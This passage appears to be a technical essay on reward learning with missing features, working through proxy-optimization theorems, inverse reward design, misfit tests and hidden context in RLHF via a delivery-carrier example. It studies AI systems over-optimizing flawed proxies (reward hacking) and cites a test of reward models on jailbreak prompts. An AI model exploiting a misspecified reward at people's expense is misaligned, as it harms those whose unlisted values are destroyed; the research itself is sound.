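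That environment is contrived because the learner goes wrong only when avoiding an animal takes between 2.99 and 3 minutes. A learner that records only minutes and tries to minimize them goes wrong whenever avoiding an animal takes less than 3 minutes. That error can occur in ordinary environments, as it did on the route past 50 animals.

### A proxy that leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an omission like this guarantees a large loss. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. The person writes a proxy utility function that counts only some of these attributes, and a robot maximizes it. Because the attributes compete for shared resources, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

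Theorem 1 of "Consequences of Misaligned AI" states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its reward omits is at its minimum there. If one weren't, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

Theorem 2 shows that for any level $u$ of true utility and any proxy that rises with each listed attribute, full optimization takes true utility to $u$ or below if the minimum of some unlisted attribute is low enough. The theorem assumes that for every $u$, the possible states with true utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

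For example, suppose a planner decides how much of a valley to use for delivery lanes and how much to leave to wildlife. Let $x$ be the speed of deliveries and $y$ the state of the wildlife, with

$$x + y \le 0, \qquad U(x,y) = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}.$$

Each unit increase in $x$ halves the harm from slow deliveries, and each unit decrease in $y$ doubles the harm to wildlife. The valley starts at $x = -2$ and $y = 2$, and the planner's reward depends only on $x$.

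| Delivery speed $x$ | Wildlife $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32.03 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The first two units of extra speed improve the outcome, and the next two cancel that improvement. After that, each additional unit roughly doubles the harm.

This example illustrates the proof of Theorem 2. The highest delivery speed among states with a utility of at least −4.25 is 2. The planner can always go faster by taking a little more from wildlife, and once the speed exceeds 2, utility must be below −4.25.

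### When the loss is limited

The planner does this much damage only if wildlife can get that bad. If $y$ couldn't fall below −1, the planner would stop at $x = 1$ with a utility of −2.5, which is better than where it started. With fixed minimums, the loss in this example is finite. In the theorem, "arbitrarily low" utility means that for any level we name, a low enough minimum would lead the planner to push utility down to that level.

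Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition on closed and bounded sets holds if, among other things, each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute benefits the person less as that attribute increases. IRL usually assumes a weighted sum, in which every unit of a given attribute is worth the same. If the true utility is $2x + y$, moving a unit from wildlife to deliveries always gains 1, so ignoring wildlife does no harm, but if it is $x + 2y$, the same move always loses 1. A weighted sum can therefore still lead to a large loss, but with a straight-line constraint like this one, the theorem no longer guarantees one for every proxy.

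If deliveries and wildlife had separate budgets, such as $x \le 5$ and $y \le 5$, the planner would gain nothing by harming wildlife. It might still do so by accident, because the harm doesn't lower its reward. The result also assumes that the planner optimizes fully. A planner that stopped at $x = 0$ would leave the valley in its best possible state.

The loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. The designers of a content recommender care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first and then falls. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, it peaks when each is about 7.1 and the other two are 0. True utility is then 14.1, compared with a maximum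 of 20.

The theorem uses a handwritten proxy, but its proof also covers a reward learned from demonstrations if that reward stays fixed and increases with every listed attribute. IRL doesn't guarantee that the reward increases this way, since a learner whose only feature is travel time can infer that the carrier prefers long trips. The theorem also assumes that the planner can trade the missing attribute for a listed one. That assumption would fail if fast routes always had fewer animals, because a planner that saved time would also spare animals.

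### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze one remedy in which the robot must keep every unlisted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. If the valley started at $x = -3$ and $y = 0$, with three units of resources unused, the planner could raise $x$ to 0 and improve utility from −9 to −2. From the original start of $x = -2$ and $y = 2$, the planner couldn't do anything, because all the resources are already in use.

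Their other remedy is to let the person watch what happens and regularly replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a robot that might ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain, so they assume the robot wastes no resources. The person then lists the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. Utility rises as long as the robot moves only a short distance between updates.

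At the start, an extra unit of resources is worth 16 times as much for deliveries as for wildlife, so the person lists deliveries. At $x = 0$, an extra unit is worth the same for both, and the person stops the planner, which has reached the best possible state. With more attributes, this process can stall early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies avoids this. The person lists the most and least valuable attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while keeping the rest constant.

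Both remedies require something that a learner with an omitted feature lacks. To keep wildlife constant, the planner has to detect changes in it, at least indirectly. To update the proxy, the person has to be able to add wildlife to it later. The model allows this because it limits how many attributes the proxy can contain at once, but not which ones. If wildlife could never be added, the person could only switch the planner off.

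In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers deleted the term that rewards higher vehicle speeds from the true reward for a traffic-control task. Their method repaired the reward after one round of asking for preferences. This is encouraging, but the test removed a term from the reward function, and a repair like this can work only if its inputs still carry information about speed.

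### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to make a robot cautious about whatever its designer forgot. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and doesn't consider lava. If the robot optimizes her reward as written, it may later drive through lava.

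Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose weights $\tilde w$ that lead to good behavior in the environment where she tested them:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^\star) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^\star\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

Here $w^\star$ are the true weights, $\phi(\xi)$ are the feature totals along the robot's path $\xi$ when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. The test environment had no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on this probability. After applying Bayes' theorem, the robot is as uncertain about that weight as it was before.

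The robot then samples possible weights and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Suppose a designer tests a reward of −1 per minute on the motorway and the road, where there are no animals. A learner that also counts animals is left with three possible weights per animal, −5, 0 and 5. It has to choose between the 10-minute road and the 8-minute meadow with one animal.

| Route | Weight of −5 | Weight of 0 | Weight of 5 | Average | Worst case |
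|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Meadow | −13 | −8 | −3 | −8 | −13 |

Maximizing the average reward would send it through the meadow, because averaging ignores the uncertainty. Planning for the worst case keeps it on the road, but would do so even if the carrier loved seeing animals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would likewise avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

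Worst-case planning can also depend on how someone happens to code a feature. If the learner had the same three possible weights but recorded a 1 for an empty route and a 0 for one with an animal, the road's worst case would be −15 and the meadow would always score −8, so the learner would take the meadow. Measuring each feature relative to its average in the test environment fixes the problem in this example, and the same approach worked best in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

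In this example, the planner's caution comes from the prior. Under the earlier normal prior, which made a penalty above 2 per animal very unlikely, a planner that drew 1,000 samples would have about a 3% chance of finding one that kept it off the meadow.

This approach carries over to IRL fairly directly. To simplify the calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compute how it would behave under the written reward in the test environment, then run maximum-entropy IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behavior. A Bayesian learner with real demonstrations has the same uncertainty about features that never varied. A learner that returns a single reward function discards the uncertainty that this kind of planning needs.

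### Overlooked and unrepresentable features

Lava is an overlooked feature in the first experiments with this method. Alice doesn't think about it, but the robot has an indicator for lava, so it could represent a penalty for it. A learner can't represent an omitted feature, so it couldn't represent a penalty for one.

An overlooked feature may do no harm until it starts to vary. In one experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, the researchers fixed the weights of the three features that varied least in the data at 1, although the true weights were 8, 3 and 8. This did almost no harm, but the same weights might do harm in an environment where those features varied more.

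Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a harder experiment without a lava indicator. The robot observed a different pattern of 50 numbers for each type of terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. Lava made up 5% of the new environment. The robot usually avoided it, because some weighted sums of the 50 numbers penalized lava and fitted the designer's reward just as well. Lava was therefore still representable, so the experiment doesn't show that the method handles unrepresentable features. The method did worse when the designer's reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of using a weighted sum of the raw numbers to match behavior planned on classified terrain.

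"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, it would have three weights to set the rewards of four types of terrain, and probably no combination would be right. The robot could detect that lava looked different but still have no good way to penalize it.

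Worst-case planning offers no protection when there is no difference in the inputs. If a learner records only minutes and is sure of the penalty per minute, it scores the meadow at −8 and the road at −10 under every weight it considers. The worst case for each route is then the same as the average, so the learner takes the meadow.

### When every attribute is on the list

A complete list of features doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too narrow a range of proxies, since a proxy can count every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a theorem about such proxies, assuming that the attributes are bounded. If there is a state with low true utility where no attribute can increase without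 another decreasing, then some proxy that rises with every attribute leads a strong enough optimizer to true utility that low or lower.

An ordinary learner in the valley could end up with a proxy like this. At the start, an extra unit of delivery speed is worth 16 times as much as an extra unit of wildlife. A learner that saw only choices near that point, and could represent reward only as a weighted sum, might correctly infer a reward of $16x + y$. If the minimum for wildlife is −10, maximizing this reward leads to $x = 10$ and $y = -10$, the same result as if the learner had left wildlife out.

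Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, every proxy that omits the wrong attribute leads to a bad outcome. Cross and colleagues prove only that some complete proxies do, and they don't estimate how likely a learner is to find such a proxy. They assume that their proxy came from a training process with certain guarantees, but they don't say whether it was written or learned.

Optimization can also expose an error in the behavior model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies a reward that is learned from comparisons and can be any function of the state.

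That paper, from 2025, gives a three-state example in which the learned reward equals the optimal value function, apart from a constant, so a state's learned reward includes the value of what the state leads to as well as its own reward. With one choice of numbers, the best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step, but a planner that maximizes the learned reward earns −1. The example has no missing features, so a disastrous plan doesn't prove that a feature was omitted.

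### How much a fixed reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed reward needs to contain before a very capable planner can safely maximize it. Their result covers written and learned rewards alike. To reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the reward must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

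bits of information about the true reward. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$ of yes. The number $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable planner could bring about any one particular outcome. The number $v$ is small when maximizing an arbitrary reward reliably leads to outcomes worth almost nothing.

With $V^\dagger$ = 0.5, $v$ = 0.001 and $p$ = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impractically large because they think describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and a planner would need millions or billions of such outcomes in case some could not be reached.

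The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although an extension allows groups of outcomes with the same value. The carrier's reward violates this assumption because two weights determine the value of every possible route. His difficulty is getting animals onto the list, which the bound doesn't measure.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can help. For any limit on how much information a reward carries, however small, some reward within that limit, optimized to some degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. In the valley, the planner should stop at $x = 0$, but a planner that counts only deliveries cannot tell when it has reached that point.

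## Whether demonstrations can reveal that a feature is missing

A learner that knew its reward omitted a feature could ask for help, or at least optimize less hard. One possible sign of an omission is that none of the learner's candidate rewards explains the demonstrations well.

### Where a learner settles when every candidate is wrong

With unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood learner settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the demonstrator's behavior in KL divergence, because a candidate's average negative log-likelihood equals that divergence plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The argument for the bound from Hong and colleagues relies on the same fact. Lecture notes from Stanford derive the result and cite Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) for the technical conditions.

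For the learner that records only minutes, the divergences are as follows.

| Cost per minute | Motorway-or-road days | Road-or-meadow days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A cost of 1 is correct and predicts the motorway days perfectly, but it predicts the meadow days so badly that the learner estimates 0.33 instead.

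Bayesian learners behave similarly. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support that have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that several points can remain in the limit and that the posterior may never converge.

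For example, suppose another carrier minds an animal as much as two extra minutes. The road and the meadow are equally good for him, so he takes each half the time. His learner allows only two possibilities, a cost of 1 per minute or a cost of −1. Each meadow trip multiplies the odds in favor of a cost of 1 by about 7.4, and each road trip divides them by 7.4. After 100 trips, a split of 55 to 45 would be unsurprising, but it gives odds of almost 500 million to one. Later trips will eventually reverse the lead, so the learner keeps switching from near certainty in one wrong answer to near certainty in the other.

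A posterior can also settle on a wrong value, because it narrows whenever the other candidates fit worse. After 200 trips, split evenly between the two kinds of day, the original carrier's learner has a posterior centered around 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The true cost per minute is more than 12 standard deviations away. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that when the model is wrong, a 95% credible interval can contain the quantity of interest much more or less often than 95% of the time, even if the learner can identify that quantity.

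### What the omission does to the visible weights

The effect on the weights the learner can see depends on whether the omitted feature is related to the listed ones.

Suppose the carrier chooses between two routes, one of them two minutes shorter, and every day exactly one of the two has an animal on it, with equal chances. The shorter route is then better by 5 or worse by 1, and he takes it

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-1) \approx 63\%$$

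of the time. If there were no animals, he would take it 88% of the time. A learner that records only minutes infers a cost of 0.27 per minute instead of 1.

So even an unrelated omitted feature shrinks the visible weight, whereas omitting an unrelated variable from an ordinary linear regression doesn't bias the other coefficients. This happens because the size of the weights in a Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$ also determines how predictable the choices are. The animals make the carrier less predictable to a learner that can't see them, and the learner can account for this only by lowering the weight.

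The damage is limited here because the carrier still takes the shorter route more than half the time, so the learner correctly infers that he prefers short trips. But the omission is hard to notice. Suppose the routes differ by two minutes on half the days and by four minutes on the other half. The learner's best single cost is then about 0.40, and it predicts that he takes the shorter route on 69% of the two-minute days and 83% of the four-minute days. The true rates are 63% and 87%. It would take a few hundred trips of each kind to distinguish these differences from chance.

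A correlated omitted feature shifts its weight onto the listed ones. If two routes differ by $\Delta m$ minutes and $\Delta a$ animals, the cost per minute that reproduces the carrier's choice between them is

$$\hat w = 1 + 3\,\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta m}.$$

The meadow has one more animal than the road and takes two minutes less, so the ratio is −0.5. The learner's cost is also −0.5, which wrongly implies that the carrier likes long trips. If every route had one animal for every two minutes, the ratio would be 0.5 and the cost 2.5. Between the motorway and the road, the ratio is 0 and the learner finds the true cost of 1.

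If the ratio is the same in every comparison, the learner fits the carrier's choices perfectly. Otherwise, no single cost is right for all of them, so some misfit remains however much data the learner has.

### When the misfit is visible

The carrier's two kinds of day have different ratios, so a learner trained on both should be able to detect a problem. It predicts that he takes the road over the meadow 34% of the time, but he does so 73% of the time. In 20 such days he would typically take the road about 15 times. If the learner's prediction were right, he would take it 15 or more times in only about one of every 4,000 sets of 20 such days.

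The mismatch is visible only if predictions and choices are compared separately for each kind of day. Comparing average trip times would not reveal it, because trip time is a listed feature and a Boltzmann learner's predictions match the demonstrated average of every listed feature.

The overall fit can also look excellent if the revealing days are rare. When only one day in 100 is a road-or-meadow day, the learner's cost is 0.96 per minute and its average divergence is 0.01. But on those rare days, it predicts that the carrier will take the road 13% of the time. About 500 trips are needed to see five such days. If he takes the road on four of them, that is strong evidence against the model, but an analyst who looks only at the average fit could miss it.

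With only road-or-meadow days, a cost of −0.5 reproduces the carrier's choices exactly, so the designer finds no misfit. The only hint of a problem is that a negative cost implausibly implies he enjoys long trips. A designer who is sure that nobody does could require the cost to be at least 0. The best fit would then be a cost of 0, which predicts that he takes the road half the time. Because the constrained model is less flexible, it can't match his choices, and the misfit becomes visible.

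*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) uses this kind of boundary solution to define misspecification. If the closest candidate is on the edge of the allowed set and the fit would improve beyond it, the prior's support doesn't contain the best parameter. Here that parameter is −0.5, which fits the choices but misdescribes the carrier. A boundary solution is therefore a reason to look for a missing feature, but relaxing the boundary would be the wrong fix.

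If the data include only days when the choice was between the motorway and the road, even this hint disappears. The learner finds the right cost per minute and predicts every choice correctly, so no test on these data could reveal that the carrier minds disturbing animals.

### A robot arm that measures its own confusion

Bobu and colleagues tested whether a low estimate of $\beta$, which they read as low confidence, can reveal a missing feature. Because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves the predictions unchanged, they fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. The robot considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

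Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was the feature listed? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right feature, with high confidence after 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
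| Keep the cup away from their own body | no | no clear favorite, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, with the person in a different starting position | no | from some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The first two results are what the method is meant to produce. In the third, some movements away from the person also led away from the laptop, so the robot could explain them with a feature it already had, much as the minutes-only learner explains the road-or-meadow days. Other demonstrators took a short path without regard to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for those demonstrations. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence compared with the genuine laptop task, though the laptop explanation remained slightly ahead.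 The variation among the demonstrations helped, but nobody had planned it.

The fourth result is a false alarm. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every step, so the best movement by that measure goes straight down and then stays just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. They cared about a listed feature, but their movements didn't optimize it as the robot measured it.

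Bobu and colleagues also had 12 participants push the robot while it moved, in four tasks that compared a robot that learned from every push with one that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. The second robot ended up closer to the desired movement when the person was correcting an unlisted feature ($p$ = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was listed. Participants reported that the second robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it. They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the person meant by it.

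To decide what counted as a low $\beta$, the researchers first collected pushes from another 12 people and calculated $\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. On average, $\beta$ was higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. Removing known features is a sensible way to set the threshold, but it assumes that features nobody thought of affect $\beta$ in a similar way.

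A low $\beta$ is also a cruder signal than a wrong prediction, because it doesn't distinguish a missing feature from noisy choices. Suppose another carrier cares only about minutes but chooses very noisily, with a $\beta$ of 0.33. A minutes-only learner with a fixed cost of 1 fits the same $\beta$ to him as to the original carrier. Its predictions of 79% for the motorway and 34% for the road over the meadow are both correct for the noisy carrier and both wrong for the original one.

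### Orders that no weight can explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* tests for missing features in a different way. In its simulations, a person orders a robot to take one of 10 actions, each described by 10 random features, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person sometimes gives a bad order, so a robot that learns what the person values can do better than one that always obeys.

The test uses the first 10 orders, which the robot always follows. For each order, the robot calculates which action it would choose if that order were its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood learner would choose the ordered action whenever some weights make it the best action. With 10 random actions and all 10 features, such weights always exist. With fewer features, some actions may not be best under any weights. If the robot's calculated choices often differ from the orders, it is probably missing a feature,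 and it switches to obeying every order.

In the simulations, this robot earned more than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did equally well when none were.

The carrier's learner could use the same test. Suppose he can choose a 6-minute route with two animals, a clear 8-minute route or a clear 10-minute route. Under his true reward, the 8-minute route is best, and he takes it 87% of the time. If only minutes mattered, the best route would be the shortest or the longest, depending on the sign of the weight on minutes, so a learner that records only minutes can't explain why he prefers the 8-minute route.

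The test is less sensitive than checking predictions because it ignores how often the carrier makes each choice, and the evidence of a missing feature is in those frequencies. When he has only two routes of different lengths, either is best under some weight on minutes, so the test would not detect a missing feature on his original road-or-meadow and motorway-or-road days.

Assuming the wrong noise level can't trigger the test, because the paper proves that a maximum-likelihood robot chooses the same actions whatever noise level it assumes. Other errors in the behavior model can trigger it, though. For example, if the carrier cared only about minutes but wrongly believed that the 6-minute route took 11, he would take the 8-minute route 84% of the time.

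### Why misfit doesn't say which assumption failed

Every prediction depends on both a reward and a behavior model, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Bobu and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from an incorrect Boltzmann model.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They define a planner as a process that turns a reward function into a policy. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the given policy. A learner with complete data on the carrier's behavior but no information about his planner therefore can't rule out any reward function.

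A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner invented to rescue a bad reward sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they construct three degenerate explanations of any observed policy:

1. The person values nothing, and their planner always produces this policy.
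2. The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these three explanations from the policy itself. Every correct explanation must also reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than these. A fourth problem is that reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. By this measure, the explanation that a carrier dislikes delays and tries to avoid them is about as simple as the explanation that he loves delays and consistently acts against his own interests.

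The argument has two weaker parts. Program length depends on the programming language, and the theorem fails for some contrived languages, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict it to "reasonable" ones. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an account of human bias needs so much detail. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

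However, the first theorem doesn't depend on either of these. It means that misfit is evidence of a missing feature only as far as we trust the behavior model. The carrier's choices on the two kinds of day would prove that minutes alone can't express his reward if we were certain that he was Boltzmann-rational and knew the routes, but they are much weaker evidence if we think he may be wrong about travel times.

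Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary extra beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. If we told the carrier that the meadow takes 8 minutes and he still took the road 73% of the time, most of us would conclude that he has another reason to avoid the meadow, because we assume that he believed us and used the information. That assumption seems reasonable, but we didn't get it from the record of his trips.

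### Hidden context in comparisons

The same problem occurs when people compare options directly, as when developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the learned reward model. It can be a fact that only the person sees, the person's identity, or the criterion they were told to use.

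"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a standard learner with unlimited comparisons ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users are wealthier and would slightly prefer to read something else.

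If hidden context affects every option's utility with independent noise from the same distribution, the two rankings agree under a mild further condition. This case resembles the one where an unrelated omitted feature only made the carrier look noisier. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

A learner can sometimes detect hidden context even when it can't determine this ranking. In the earlier example, the meadow is empty on three days out of four and has four animals on the other days, and the learner can't tell the two kinds of day apart. A single comparison with the road gave the learner no reason to suspect hidden context. Suppose the carrier also chooses between the meadow and clear routes of other lengths, each with a penalty of 1 per minute.

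| Length of the clear route | How often he takes the meadow | Reward for the meadow that would explain this |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 54.8% | −8.8 |
| 12 minutes | 73.7% | −11.0 |
| 15 minutes | 75.1% | −13.9 |

No single reward for the meadow fits all three rows. His choices barely change between 12 and 15 minutes, because he almost always takes the meadow when it is empty and almost never when it isn't.

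Distributional preference learning uses patterns like this by giving each option a range of possible utilities instead of one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these ranges to calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain. They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. People had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include the criterion.

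| Training data | $r^2$, first version | $r^2$, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The first version describes each option's utility by a mean and a variance, and the second assigns a probability to each of several utility levels. In both, combining the criteria lowers $r^2$, so the method detects that information is missing but doesn't identify it. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 isn't evidence of a missing feature by itself, because the first version gives that value for the mixture and the second gives it for a single criterion. The drop is informative here because the researchers could separate the data by the hidden variable, which a designer who doesn't know what is missing can't do.

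The ranges of utility also help in making cautious choices. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A model of the second version that judged each answer by the low end of its range preferred the harmful answer for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

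Siththaranjan and colleagues also count irrational and noisy decisions as hidden context. A wide range of utilities could therefore come from a missing feature, disagreement among the people giving feedback, or mistakes.

### From an alarm to a feature

None of these tests shows which feature is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which tested the method of ignoring unexplained pushes, says that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model. But it warns that one correction is very little evidence for choosing among the many features the robot might be missing.

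Recent methods mostly help a robot choose among the inputs it already has. For example, with the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot can ask about a feature only if it has a value for that feature in every demonstration.

*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to decide from a person's instructions which parts of the robot's input matter, then trains the reward to ignore the rest. This could help with a correlation like the one between the laptop and the person's body if the robot's input includes the body's position. Otherwise, masking out the laptop wouldn't add the missing information about the body.

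One advantage of instructions over demonstrations is that they can mention things the robot doesn't record. If the carrier says "watch out for the animals", a learner that records only time can't turn this into a weight, but its designer can add a feature that counts animals.

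## How to read and state a robustness claim without overreading it

A carrier won't always be there to warn the designer about animals, so the designer might look for reassurance in published theorems. A learner that tolerates some errors may seem likely to tolerate a slightly incomplete list of features too.

Neither Skalse and Abate nor Hong and colleagues claim this, so the overreading is a risk rather than a documented mistake. The risk is most serious when the missing feature matters morally, as harm to animals does, because a designer reassured by the result has no reason to look for it.

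### Where the wording can mislead

The word "misspecification" can refer to a wrong behavior model, a wrong prior or a missing feature. In an AIhub article summarizing their first paper, Skalse and Abate describe the Boltzmann-rational model as "robust to at least moderate misspecification". Someone who sees only that phrase could think it covers a learner that has most of the right features. Similarly, they write in their sensitivity paper that their analysis "covers all forms of misspecification, within a single framework". In both places they mean errors in the behavior model. But near the end of that paper they also recommend planners that "assume that the reward function may be misspecified", which is a different problem.

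The word "true" can mislead too. Hong and colleagues call $\theta^*$ "the true reward function parameters", but under their Assumption 1 these are the parameters that best fit the recorded data. Suppose we know the carrier's cost per minute, and he takes the road instead of the meadow on 16 days out of 20, slightly more often than usual. The best-fitting cost per animal is then about 3.4, so Assumption 1 would make 3.4 the "true" value, although his real cost is 3. If the learner records only minutes, $\theta^*$ is only a cost per minute, and an estimate close to $\theta^*$ may still be far from what the carrier values.

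Skalse and Abate define robustness relative to a set of rewards and add that "our results apply for any choice of" this set. The set can be chosen freely, but the results cover only the rewards in it, though the phrase is easy to misread as "any reward". For example, if a designer chooses the set of rewards that depend only on minutes, the results cover only carriers who care about nothing but minutes.

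Experiments can mislead in a similar way. Hong and colleagues conclude that "reward learning improves as we obtain better human models". But even in the test with real volunteers, they scored the learner only on the position of the landing pad. If some volunteers also wanted to save fuel or land gently, the learner could have missed this and still received a perfect score.

A prior over weights expresses uncertainty only about how much the listed features matter. For example, a learner that records only minutes can give equal probability to a penalty of 0.1 or 10 per minute and still have no feature for animals. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally as well as how much, so results about priors might sound as if they cover more than they do. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate consider extra assumptions about the true reward and about how the learner picks among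 candidates, and find that their analysis "remains largely unchanged by such generalisations". That finding does not extend to features the learner leaves out.

### When a better behavior model makes the reward worse

Hong and colleagues come closest to the overreading when they write in their introduction that, if more accurate behavior models guarantee more accurate rewards, "improving such models will make AI agents more aligned with us". They infer from their upper bound on the reward error that refining the model "will monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward".

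This inference is too strong even when the learner has every feature, because the error can grow while the upper bound on it shrinks. When a feature is missing, correcting the behavior model can substantially increase the error.

Suppose a learner that records only minutes sees only road-or-meadow days, and wrongly assumes that the carrier believes the meadow takes 11 minutes. It thinks he takes the 10-minute road to save time, and it infers the correct cost of 1 per minute. Someone then tells the learner that he knows the meadow takes 8 minutes. The behavior model is now exactly right, but the learner infers a cost of −0.5 per minute. It would choose a clear 20-minute road over a clear 10-minute one, which it wouldn't have done before the correction.

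The false belief had been standing in for the carrier's concern about animals. When the designer removed that belief, the learner had to account for the carrier's choices using its only feature.

### What the researchers warn about

Hong and colleagues warn that someone might rely on their upper bound when log-concavity doesn't hold and get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". They don't mention omitted features here, but the danger is similar because a learner can fit its data perfectly and still lack a feature.

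They also point out that reward learning doesn't settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. This is a separate problem from omission. Suppose a second carrier drives the same routes and doesn't mind disturbing animals. A learner with both features would correctly infer that his cost per animal is zero, but his reward is a bad guide if harm to animals matters morally.

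Pooling the two carriers' data doesn't solve this. Suppose the learner is given a cost of 1 per minute for each carrier and equal numbers of road-or-meadow choices from both, and treats them as one person. It infers a cost of about 1.7 per animal and sends both through the meadow, which is the better route only for the second carrier.

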